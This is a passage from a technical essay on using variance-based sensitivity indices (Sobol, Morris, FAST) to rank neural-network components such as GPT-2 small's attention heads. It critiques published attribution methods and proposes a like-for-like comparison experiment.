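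Morris's screening method starts from a random mask and switches all n components, one at a time, in random order. Each such path takes n + 1 runs and measures every component's effect once, with a different set of other components missing each time. Ten paths through the 156 components of GPT-2 small take 1,570 runs.

Analysts usually apply Morris's method to continuous inputs, where it gives only a rough guide to the total indices. For masks in which each component is present half the time, the mean squared effect along Morris's paths is an unbiased estimate of E[D_i²], which determines T_i. The method takes less compute because it uses ten samples instead of a thousand. If a backup head matters only when three particular heads are missing, it matters in one mask out of eight, and there is a 26% chance that none of the ten paths tests it in such a mask.

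First-order indices can be estimated from one random sample of runs, without a special design. *Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples* describes a method that goes back to Pearson in 1905. It sorts existing runs into classes by the value of one input, averages the output in each class, and divides the variance between the class averages by the total variance. For a mask, the classes are the runs with component i present and the runs with it ablated. The same N runs serve all components, so the number of runs isn't multiplied by n. This method doesn't give total indices.

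It also adds a small upward bias to each index. Even if a component does nothing, its two class averages will differ slightly by chance, which gives it an index of about 1/N on average. With 1,000 runs and 156 components, this bias adds about 0.16 to the sum of the first-order indices. With 200,000 runs and 82,944 components, it adds 0.41, which would badly distort an estimate of how additive the network is. Subtracting 1/N from each index removes most of the bias.

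**Derivative bounds.** If each component's strength x_i varies uniformly between 0 and 1, a mathematical result called the Poincaré inequality gives

T_i ≤ E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] / (π² Var f).

One backward pass yields the derivatives for all components, so 1,000 forward and backward passes are enough to estimate every bound. A low bound shows that a component is unimportant, but a high one is weak evidence of importance. If the metric depends on one component and rises steadily from 0 to 1 within the middle tenth of that component's range, the true index is 1 and the bound is above 4. Ranking components by this bound can therefore favour those with abrupt effects over those with large effects. The inequality doesn't apply to on-off masks, which have no intermediate strengths.

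| Method | Runs, 156 components | Runs, 82,944 components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 157 | 82,945 | Δ_i |
| Two matrices, N = 1,000 | 158,000 | 83 million | S_i and T_i |
| FAST, lower bound | 24,183 | 6.9 billion | S_i |
| Morris, ten paths | 1,570 | 829,450 | rough T_i |
| One random sample | 1,000 | 200,000 | S_i |

The sample sizes in the last row are examples, and the method works with any number of samples. For large networks, it is the only variance-based option here that takes about as much compute as the regression of Shah and colleagues, which can use the same runs.

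### Why small total indices are hard to rank

The word "variance" refers to two different things here. Var f, which the indices divide up, measures how much the metric changes from one mask to another. More runs give a more precise estimate of it but don't make it smaller. The variance of an estimated index measures how much the estimate would change with a new sample of masks, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Multiplying the metric by 10 multiplies Var f by 100 but leaves every index and its error unchanged.

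Because the indices square the effects, small scores cluster near zero. The single effects of heads L8H6 and L10H10 in GPT-2 small have a ratio of 11 to 1, but in an additive network their indices would have a ratio of about 120 to 1.

Many of these small indices also depend on rare events. Suppose component i has an effect of d when a certain combination of other components is missing, which happens with probability p, and no effect otherwise. If the analyst switches it in N random masks, the estimate of E[D_i²] has a relative standard error of

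√((1 − p) / (pN)).

For N = 1,000, the relative standard error is 3% at p = 1/2, 8% at p = 1/8 and 31% at p = 1/100. Distinguishing two components with p = 1/100 whose true indices differ by 20% takes about 20,000 masks per component, or more than 3 million runs for GPT-2 small. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the difference should be at least twice its standard error.

The noise also depends on the formula used to estimate the index. *Saltelli Algorithm*, a university teaching note, gives one estimate based on squared differences and another based on products of outputs. For a component that does nothing, every squared difference is exactly zero. The product formula estimates how much variance the other components explain, and the analyst then subtracts this from the total variance. When the index is small, these two numbers are nearly equal and each may be wrong by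 a few percent, so the error in their difference can easily be larger than the index.

Random replacement values can remove this advantage of squared differences. With resample ablation, two runs under the same mask can give different outputs because they draw different replacements. If this adds independent noise with variance σ² to each run's output, every total index, including those of irrelevant components, rises by σ²/Var f. Using the same replacement values in both runs of a pair avoids most of this bias.

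The R package *sensobol* (2021) offers four estimators for first-order indices and eight for total-order ones. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) tests separately how well estimators rank the inputs and how close their values are to the true ones, and it treats Jansen's squared-difference estimator as current best practice. The ranking matters more than the exact values when choosing which attention heads to keep.

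Using more than two matrices yields more comparisons per run, but Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that this did not improve the estimates. They explained that the samples then repeat more of the same input values and explore fewer new ones. Giving important inputs more samples did improve the estimates, but it added a setting to choose. An analyst could likewise use most of the runs on the components near the cut-off for a circuit.

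### How much scores vary from prompt to prompt

Even a perfectly estimated score for one prompt may not hold for the next. The best measurements of this variation are for one-at-a-time effects. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of exact edge effects in GPT-2 small was often about half the mean. For edge attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean.

Even when the standard deviation is as large as the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the mean. The choice of circuit is less stable because each edge is either kept or dropped based on a cut-off. Many edges may have scores close to the cut-off, so a slight change in scores can swap one edge for another.

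Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.561 when they resampled their prompts, but the index varied widely between models and tasks. The table gives the average overlap between EAP-IG circuits from the 100 resampled datasets and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| Model | IOI | Subject-verb agreement | Span of years |
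|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 1.00 (8%) | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.42 (21%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.69 (75%) | 0.33 (21%) |

On two of the three tasks, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on most prompts, so they may be unstable partly because they missed the mechanism. The IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned model also had only 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings, and replacing one edge in a circuit that small lowers the Jaccard index considerably. The span-of-years results are stronger evidence of instability, because those circuits matched the model on about four prompts in five and still overlapped by less than half.

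New datasets from the same generators gave more stable circuits than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.790. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the share of mismatched answers fell from 66% to 15% with the new datasets. Méloux and colleagues think this suggests that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But an average over a resampled dataset should vary about as much as one over a new dataset of the same size, so sampling noise alone can't explain the difference in stability. The datasets probably differed in size or content.

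Méloux and colleagues also varied the data and several settings together on the span-of-years task, which produced 330 circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 231 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits. Seven appeared in more than 80%, including the edge from MLP layer 10 to the logits, which appeared in 92%. The method therefore reliably excludes most of the network and finds a small core, but whether it includes the remaining edges depends on the analyst's choices.

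### A more stable gradient score

Wu and colleagues trace part of this instability to the way EAP-IG combines gradients. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, an activation a can change quickly in some steps and slowly in others. Write g_k for the gradient of the metric with respect to a at step k of K. EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient:

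(a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ_k g_k.

Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

Σ_k g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k).

In an example from Wu and colleagues' proof, an activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. Its true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is what CEAP computes. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. Both methods give a second activation its true contribution of 1, so EAP-IG ranks the two in the wrong order. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times as large, which doesn't affect their order.) Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always orders such contributions correctly when the metric is a sum of separate branches, but the proof doesn't cover branches that interact.

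To test stability on three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, keeping sentence templates separate, and compared the circuits from each pair of sets. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, but they were not consistently more faithful. Both methods score all the edges, but they used 200 steps per prompt, which is more passes than it takes to ablate every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small individually.

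Differences between sentence templates remain. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one sentence and applied it to a sentence with a different structure. On this second sentence, the full model gave plural verbs a probability 0.12 higher than singular verbs, but the circuit gave them a probability 0.22 lower.

Other apparent differences come from dividing by a small number. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges reproduced the full model's behaviour with an error of 27%, but adding more edges raised the error to about 8,000%. Across sentences, Wu and colleagues found that such extreme values usually occur where the full model's response is close to zero, and that the absolute error there tends to be small. They recommend summing the errors and the responses over all prompts, then dividing the total error by the total response.

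The same advice applies to Sobol indices. On a prompt where ablation barely changes the metric, Var f is close to zero, and a component can have a large index without any practical effect. Averaging the indices would give that prompt as much weight as any other, whereas averaging the variances first, as in the design with a new prompt for each row, gives more weight to prompts where ablation changes the metric more.

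## Variance indices tried on neural networks

Variance indices take little computation in a small network, and people used them for pruning long before transformers existed. Lauret, Fock and Mara (2006), in *A node pruning algorithm based on a Fourier amplitude sensitivity test method*, applied FAST to the hidden units of a fully connected network. Their method calculates the fraction of the output's variance that each unit in a layer accounts for, and the units with the smallest fractions are candidates for removal. In their experiments, this controlled a network's complexity effectively.

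A network like this can be a poor test of the argument about interactions. If there is one hidden layer and the output unit is linear, the output is

y = b + Σ_i v_i h_i,

where h_i is the output of hidden unit i and v_i its weight. This is additive in the hidden units. If the units varied independently, their indices would be v_i² Var h_i divided by the sum of the same quantity over all units, which an analyst could compute from the weights and one pass over the data. Variance indices have more to offer when further nonlinear layers follow the units.

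### Regions of an image

Fel and colleagues tested total indices on much larger networks, but scored regions of the input. They divided each image into an 11 × 11 grid of 121 regions and used the two-matrix design with N = 32, which takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 forward passes. They filled the matrices from a low-discrepancy sequence, whose points cover the cube more evenly than random points.

Two of the methods they compared with their own, occlusion and RISE, correspond to the other approaches to ablation. Occlusion hides one region at a time. RISE hides about half the image at random, repeats this 8,000 times, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score it produced. A region's value is then proportional to the average class score when that region is visible. With independent masks, this ranks regions in the same order as the average of D_i over base states, so RISE is in effect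 a signed joint score, close to a Banzhaf value.

The deletion test turns pixels grey, starting with those that a method ranks highest, and tracks the network's score for the class. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so lower numbers are better. The table gives averages over 2,000 ImageNet images.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
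| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| First-order index | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| Total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Random pixels | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total index beats RISE on all four networks, though by only 0.006 to 0.015, and uses half as many passes. Integrated gradients, which requires access to the network's internals, does better on three of the four.

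Missed interactions can't fully explain Occlusion's poor results. Missing them should make a ranking uninformative, but Occlusion does far worse than removing pixels at random. Part of the reason may be that random deletion scatters grey dots over the entire picture and damages every region at once, whereas deleting patch by patch leaves most regions intact for a while. That would make random pixels a hard baseline for any patch-based method, but it would not explain the large gap between Occlusion and the other patch methods. I would not use these figures to measure how much single ablation misses.

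Fel and colleagues take the gap between the two Sobol indices as evidence that interactions between regions matter, but at N = 32 the first-order estimate is mostly noise. Suppose the score were additive and all 121 regions equally important, so that every index was 1/121, or about 0.008. With ordinary random sampling, the part of the first-order estimate's error that differs between regions would have a standard deviation of about 2√(0.008/32) = 0.03, four times the index. The total-index estimate would have an error of about 0.002. Spreading the masks evenly reduces both errors, but the first-order ranking would probably still do worse than the total-index ranking on the deletion test, even in a network without interactions.

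Lower noise may also explain part of the total index's advantage over RISE. Using a common 7 × 7 grid, Fel and colleagues compared each method's ranking after fewer passes with its ranking after 10,000. The total index reached a rank correlation of 0.8 after 1,000 passes and 0.97 after 7,000, while RISE reached 0.65 and 0.73. The matrix design compares pairs of runs that differ in one region, which cancels any contribution the other regions make to both runs. RISE compares averages over unrelated masks. The pairing would reduce noise even if the differences were not squared.

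A second benchmark, the pointing game, measures how often a method's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the hand-drawn box around the object. The total index scored higher than RISE in all four combinations of dataset and network, for example 54.6% versus 50.8% with VGG16 on the COCO photographs. It took 6.4 seconds per image, while RISE took 13.2. Grad-CAM, a gradient method, scored within about one percentage point of the total index in every combination and took 0.015 seconds per image.

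### Words, and the return of the sign

The same comparison gave a different result on text. Fel and colleagues removed up to 20 words from each of 1,000 film reviews, in order of importance, and measured how well two sentiment classifiers still performed. Lower performance again indicates a better attribution method.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
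| Total index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Total index with a sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |

Removing one word at a time scored best on both classifiers, although it takes only one run per word. Fel and colleagues attribute the total index's worse scores to its masks, which removed half the words on average and therefore often destroyed the evidence for the classification. When they removed only about 5% of words per mask, the total index's score on BERT improved to 0.527, level with single-word removal. This agrees with the low-rate limit, in which the total index reduces to the squared effect of removing a single word.

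The third row comes from a variant that multiplies each total index by the sign of the one-at-a-time effect. This helped on reviews because a word that counts against the predicted sentiment can have a large total index even though deleting it raises the class score. It also helped in three of the four pointing-game combinations, probably because those photographs often contain several objects. On ImageNet deletion, where most images show one object, the variant did worse than the plain index on every network.

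Taking the sign from single removal brings back the problem with redundancy. In the OR network both single effects are zero, so the signed variant gives both components a score of zero. When an effect is near zero but nonzero, its sign may be nearly random. It would be better to take the sign from the average of D_i over the same paired runs, which would require no extra runs.

None of this transfers directly to attributing behaviour to components. Ablating a head changes the input of every later layer, and some later heads compensate, whereas hiding one part of an image leaves the other parts unchanged. The number of units is also very different. With N = 32, the same design would take 727,000 passes per image for the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 and 4,672 passes for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which is not many more than one of these image explanations takes.

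### Concepts and single units

COCKATIEL, a method described in *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), moves the masks inside the network. It writes a text classifier's internal activations as a product U Wᵀ, in which W holds a set of concept directions and U records how strongly each concept is present. A mask M then scales the concepts, and the rest of the classifier, c, turns the result into an output:

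Y = c((U ⊙ M) Wᵀ),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The total index of a concept, estimated with Jansen's formula, is its score. This is a genuine random-mask index, because the experimenter draws the masks independently and changes many concepts at once.

Scoring concepts is still quite different from scoring heads or layers. The analyst chooses the factorisation that produces the concepts, and they are all at the same depth in the network. Removing one concept therefore can't strengthen another, so any interaction between them must arise in later layers. This design doesn't cover backup heads that are in a later layer than the heads they replace.

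Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, reverse the direction of the analysis by treating the activation of a unit in AlexNet, VGG11 or ResNet18 as the output. The inputs are the settings of image augmentations, which are deliberate changes to a picture such as altering its geometry or colours. The paper uses Sobol indices and Shapley effects to divide the variance of the activation among the augmentations. This shows which changes a unit responds to, but not whether the network's answer depends on the unit, since a unit can respond strongly to a colour change and have no influence on the predicted class.

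Kharyuk and colleagues use variance indices to choose which activations to mask, then check whether the resulting damage matches the augmentation in question. This separate ablation step provides the evidence that the chosen units matter.

### Swapping and zeroing in GPT-2 small

The closest published attempt is Guo and colleagues' activation-resampling index, part of their Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD) method. They divide GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one for each attention layer and one for each MLP layer, and intervene only at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The output metric Y is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

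Each group undergoes two interventions on the same prompt. The swap replaces its output with its output on a donor prompt, chosen from the ten nearest neighbours. The other intervention replaces its output with zeros. The swap gives the activation-resampling index, here called ST_swap. Zeroing gives a second score with the same denominator:

ST_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var Y).

The difference between the two indices, δ = ST_swap − ST_zero, is meant to separate two roles. Guo and colleagues call a group a content channel when δ is positive, which means that wrong content does more harm than no content. When δ is negative, they call the group a substrate, meaning that the computation needs it regardless of the prompt.

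The main result is that the first MLP layer (MLP0) ranks 1st of 24 components by the swap score on 500 pairs of factual recall prompts. It scores 0.181, and attention layer 9 is second at 0.044. Zero ablation ranks MLP0 9th, direct contribution to the logits ranks it 11th, and AtP\* ranks it 13th. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first as the next token. Replacing MLP0's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" drops "Yahoo" to 95th.

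MLP0's score is 0.214 when the donor differs in both subject and relation, 0.172 when the subject is the same, and 0.081 when the relation is the same. For attention layer 9, using a donor with the same subject lowers the score from 0.067 to 0.014. From these differences, Guo and colleagues conclude that MLP0 carries the relation and that attention layer 9 retrieves facts about the subject. Among the heads of layers 9 to 11, L9H8 has the highest swap score, and earlier work had also linked it to factual retrieval.

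The MLP0 result may have a simpler explanation. Only one attention layer runs before MLP0, so its output at the last position probably depends mostly on the last token. Swapping that output in the Yahoo example would then be much like changing the prompt's last word from "by" to "in". Donors with the same relation often share the template's wording, which would explain why they do less damage.

The pattern changes with the task. On IOI, attention layer 9, which contains two of the three name movers, has the largest positive δ (0.446), while δ for MLP0 is negative (−0.122). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer has the largest swap score on factual recall. Its δ is strongly negative, which makes it a substrate by Guo and colleagues' own definition, although they present the result as the same early-layer effect in a different module. MLP0 is in Qwen's top three and has a positive δ, with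 a swap score 5.37 times its zero score. The Qwen result therefore replicates the sign of δ at MLP0 better than it replicates the ranking.

### A ranking by squared single effects

Like any activation-resampling index, ST_swap ranks the groups by their mean squared effect when resampled one at a time, and no run removes two groups together.

This ranking uses a different replacement value from the zero-ablation ranking in the pruning test, and it averages squared effects instead of drops in the metric. Squaring favours groups with large effects on a few prompts. For example, a group that lowers the metric by 1 on every prompt has a mean drop of 1 and a mean square of 1. A group that lowers it by 4 on a tenth of the prompts, with no effect on the rest, has a mean drop of only 0.4 but a mean square of 1.6, so it ranks above the first group when effects are squared.

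MLP0 looks like the second kind. Its swap score varies widely between relations, from below 0.10 for half of the 22 tested to 0.93 for one. Guo and colleagues also report that MLP0 ranks first by mean squared effect under both zero ablation and mean ablation, so swapping isn't needed to rank it first.

Little of the score is specific to content. Replacing MLP0's output with Gaussian noise gives 0.101, more than half of the 0.181 from matched donors. Donors from the unrelated IOI task give 0.196. For attention layer 9, noise gives 0.033 and matched donors give 0.044. The choice of donor within the task also barely matters, as random donors give MLP0 about the same score as near neighbours.

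### The contrast between swapping and zeroing

A linear approximation shows what δ measures. Suppose a group contributes c + v to the metric, where c is constant and v varies between prompts with mean zero and variance s². Swapping in the value from an independent prompt changes the metric by the difference between two draws of v, which has a mean square of 2s². Zeroing removes c + v, with a mean square of c² + s². So

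δ = (s² − c²) / (2 Var Y),

and its sign depends on whether the group's contribution varies more than it weighs on average. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, and it agrees with the result that Guo and colleagues prove under a more general model. It is a statement about one group's contribution in the intact network, and interactions don't come into it.

They check the sign of δ by using mean ablation instead of zeroing, and it stays positive for MLP0 and attention layer 9. But in the same approximation, replacing the output with its mean removes only v and gives a mean square of s², half of what swapping gives, so the difference is positive for any group whose contribution varies. A pure substrate with a little variation would give the same result, so the check can't confirm the classification.

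ST_zero also isn't a Sobol index and can exceed 1, because it sets the group's output to zero instead of redrawing it. If a metric equals one component's output, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, swapping in independent values gives a score of exactly 1, but zeroing gives (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. The threshold of 1 that Guo and colleagues use as a warning is unsuitable for ST_zero, since a large constant contribution is enough to push the score above it.

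### Keeping two groups out of 24

Guo and colleagues test a ranking by keeping its top groups and zeroing all the others at the last position. The table gives the accuracy on factual recall, with the remaining share of the original logit difference in brackets. The full model's accuracy is 91.2%.

| Ranking | 2 groups kept | 4 groups kept | 8 groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap score | 70.0% (79%) | 75.4% (50%) | 81.6% (76%) |
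| Zero ablation | 57.4% (26%) | 78.0% (45%) | 81.4% (64%) |
| Size of output | 64.2% (38%) | 64.2% (36%) | 81.4% (64%) |
| Random | 59.5% (27%) | 63.1% (36%) | 67.7% (40%) |

With two groups, the swap ranking scores 12.6 percentage points higher than zero ablation, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6 to 18.6. Zero ablation is a weak baseline here, since it does slightly worse than the average random pair. With four groups, zero ablation has the higher accuracy. With eight, the two are level on accuracy, but the swap ranking keeps more of the logit difference.

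The winning pair is MLP0 and attention layer 9, which are also the top two groups by mean squared effect under mean ablation, with scores of 0.103 and 0.027. A mean-ablation ranking would therefore have kept the same pair and reached the same 70.0%, without donors or a decomposition of variance.

Going from two groups to four lowers the remaining logit difference from 79% to 50%, even though the two new groups are the next best by the swap score. Groups that are useful in the intact network can do harm when most of the others are missing. Single effects, whether squared or not, can't reveal this kind of dependence on the base state.

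Guo and colleagues also report parameter savings, up to 77.9 million for the two-group model, because they treat zeroing a block as equivalent to removing it. The two would be equivalent if the blocks were zeroed at every position, but they were zeroed only at the last one, so attention layer 9 could still use information from earlier positions that the whole network had processed. A model without the other 22 blocks would lose that information, and its accuracy has not been measured.

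### Putting numbers into the error bound

The bound that Guo and colleagues prove on the distance between their swap score and an ideal Sobol index is, in their notation,

|ST − ST\*| ≤ (16 B ε_int + 3 ε_dep) / v₀.

B is the largest absolute value the metric can take, and v₀ is a lower bound on its variance under independent activations. The dependence error ε_dep measures how much the variance and the mean squared differences change when the activations become independent. The fidelity error ε_int is the root mean square difference between the output of an actual run and the output the ideal would assign to the same activations.

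Suppose the metric stays between −10 and 10 logits and has a variance of 4. With no dependence error, the bound becomes 160 ε_int / 4 = 40 ε_int. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the index, the fidelity error ε_int must be at most 0.0025 logits, about 1/800 of the metric's standard deviation. A fidelity error of 0.025 logits gives a bound of 1, the whole range of an index. With no fidelity error, the same guarantee requires a dependence error of at most 0.13, or about 3% of the variance.

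Another of their experiments suggests that the true fidelity error is far larger. A Sobol index redraws one input and holds the others fixed, but after a real swap the later groups change in response. When Guo and colleagues swapped MLP0 and held the late attention and MLP layers at their clean outputs, the mean squared change in the metric fell by 82%.

A swap score of 0.181 corresponds to a root mean square change of √(2 × 0.181) = 0.60 standard deviations. With the late layers held, the change is 0.60 × √0.18 = 0.26, so the outputs of the two kinds of run must differ by at least about 0.35 standard deviations. With a variance of 4, that is 0.7 logits, more than 250 times what the example allows. Holding every other group fixed, as the ideal requires, could change the exact number, but hardly by enough for the guarantee to hold.

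The bound is a worst case, and the actual error could be much smaller. In simulations with two groups, the error stayed well below the bound. But for a real transformer, the bound gives no useful assurance that the swap score approximates a Sobol index.

### A like-for-like comparison

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of random-mask total indices, one-at-a-time effects and signed joint scores on the same components of a network. The image experiments compare all three, but on image regions rather than components, and with unequal numbers of runs. The tests of COAR against single ablation leave out the total indices.

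The experiment would be feasible on GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads and 12 MLP layers make 156 components. One-at-a-time ablation on 32 prompts takes 32 × 157 = 5,024 runs and gives 32 measurements of each component's effect in the intact network. The matrix design uses a new prompt for each row, with half of the components present. It needs about 80 runs per row after skipping exchanges that leave the component's state unchanged, so 63 rows take about 5,040 runs. Each component changes state in about 31 of those rows, which gives about 31 measurements of its effect in randomly damaged networks.

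Those 31 measurements are draws of D_i, so the same runs provide two scores. Averaging their squares leads to the total index, and averaging their signed values gives the Banzhaf value. Any difference in performance between the two must come from squaring. The single effects can also be averaged with or without squaring, which makes four scores in all.

| Base state | Signed average | Average of squares |
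|---|---|---|
| Intact network | mean Δ_i | mean Δ_i² |
| Random masks | mean D_i | mean D_i², proportional to T_i |

A COAR-style regression on 5,000 unrelated masks would be a useful fifth entry. All five should use the same replacement values, because the choice of ablation operator can change a ranking as much as the choice of score can.

The test should use joint ablations and prompts that were not used to compute the scores. Correlating predicted with measured outputs would put the total indices at a disadvantage because they have no sign. A fairer target is the size of the change, |f(0) − f(m)|. An analyst can predict it for a set of components from the absolute value of the sum of their signed scores, or from the square root of the sum of their squared scores, and then compare the rank correlations. A separate test would remove the top k components in each ranking and measure how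 much the metric changes.

The sets of removed components need to be of different kinds, because each score does better on some kinds than on others. Masks that remove 5% of components leave the network nearly intact, which favours the single effects, while masks that remove half favour the scores fitted at that rate. Sets that contain both a mechanism and its backups, such as the name movers and the heads that replace them, test whether a score reflects redundancy.

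About 5,000 runs would be enough for a first attempt but not to judge rare interactions. If a component matters in only one mask out of eight, an estimate of its mean squared effect from 31 measurements has a relative standard error of 48%. Ten times as many runs would reduce this to 15%, so the comparison should report results for several numbers of runs.

If both random-mask scores beat both intact-network scores, the improvement comes from averaging over base states, and there is no reason to discard the sign of the effect. Total indices would be worth using only if they beat the signed average computed from the same runs. They are most likely to do so for components whose effect changes direction with the state of the others, as in the XOR network.
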